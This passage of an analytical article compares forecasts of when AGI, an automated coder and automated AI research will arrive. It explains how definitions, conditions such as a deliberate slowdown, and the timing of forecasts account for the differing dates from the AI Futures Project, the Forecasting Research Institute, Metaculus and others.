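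The effect of including physical work is hard to isolate because no forecast in the table gives dates from the same people with and without it. AI Impacts includes physical work in both of its questions, while the AI Futures Project's milestones and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition leave it out. Metaculus' harder question requires a robot to assemble a model car, so its date is partly a forecast about robotics. Yet forecasters there expect the first general AI system 18 years before the institute's experts expect AGI. Physical work can't explain that difference, because it should push the Metaculus date later. The institute's much higher standard for office work probably explains some of it, along with the different people each organisation asks.

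Forecasts that otherwise agree can give different dates if one is about when AGI becomes feasible and another is about when it is adopted. AI Impacts asks only about feasibility. The institute's panel predicts when most of its members will agree that AGI exists, so its date must also allow time for people to notice and accept it. The automated coder milestone depends on what a company would prefer, and it counts even if the company dismisses no one.

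Political decisions can delay feasibility. Until August, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for such delays. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed that they did not. Its dates now assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A forecaster might give a 60% chance to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on that assumption, and a 30% chance that companies or governments will slow development enough to prevent it that year. Her overall chance would be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, so whether she calls it more likely than not in 2027 depends on whether she allows for a deliberate slowdown.

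### What remains when the definitions match

The three August dates for the automated coder are the most directly comparable, because Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland published them on the same day and used the same definition, the same condition and versions of the same model. Their medians still covered 26 months, from November 2027 to January 2030, and the dates by which they were 90% confident ranged from April 2030 to October 2070. The differences come from their inputs and from how much each allows for errors in the model. Lifland adds time for unknown mistakes because this worked before. When the older *AI 2027* model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger coding milestone, he chose 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

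Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project have also given probabilities for the full automation of AI research. Early in 2026, Todd gave a 25% chance that it would happen before 2029, close to the Redwood Research post's figure of just under 30% by the same date. Both figures are much lower than the project's November forecast, but they came before METR's report and may have changed since. Mowshowitz, who wrote after the report and uses the same milestone as the project, gave a chance of a little under 50% for 2027. This suggests that people who follow the same evidence closely may now differ by only a year or so.

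The gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much wider, and definitions explain little of it. The project's top-expert-dominating AI and the institute's AGI both cover the whole range of cognitive work and leave out manual work. The project's milestone is probably harder to reach, since a top expert is better than a professional at the 90th percentile, so it should come later. But the project's 35–65% chance before 2028 implies medians around the start of 2028, about 22 years before the experts' 2050.

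Some of the 22-year difference arises because the groups made their forecasts at different times. The panel gave its forecasts in April and May, months before METR's report. Before that report, the project also expected later dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the project's December 2025 model predicted superintelligence in 2034. That is still 16 years before the panel's date, and for a milestone well beyond the panel's AGI.

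The conditions could account for several more years. A deliberate slowdown would delay the project's milestones, and the panel would need time to agree that AGI had arrived. If these added five years, the gap would still be 11 years by the older forecast and 17 by the newer one. The panel's condition has the opposite effect, because the experts' overall median is later than 2050. A reasonable estimate is that 10 to 20 years of the difference reflects real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

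Past forecasts suggest who is likely to be wrong, and in which direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had done better but were still too cautious. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic. In August 2026 the team behind it estimated that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The true date is therefore more likely to lie between the cautious and optimistic forecasts than outside them, although errors in 18-month forecasts are limited evidence about errors in 20-year forecasts.

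The AI Futures Project's record also suggests that the real disagreement is about how much AI will speed up AI research. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the forecasters expected a smaller speed-up before automation was complete. In November 2026 they raised their estimate of that speed-up and brought their dates forward again. Their definitions of the milestones stayed almost the same throughout, so this one assumption had moved their dates by several years in each direction.
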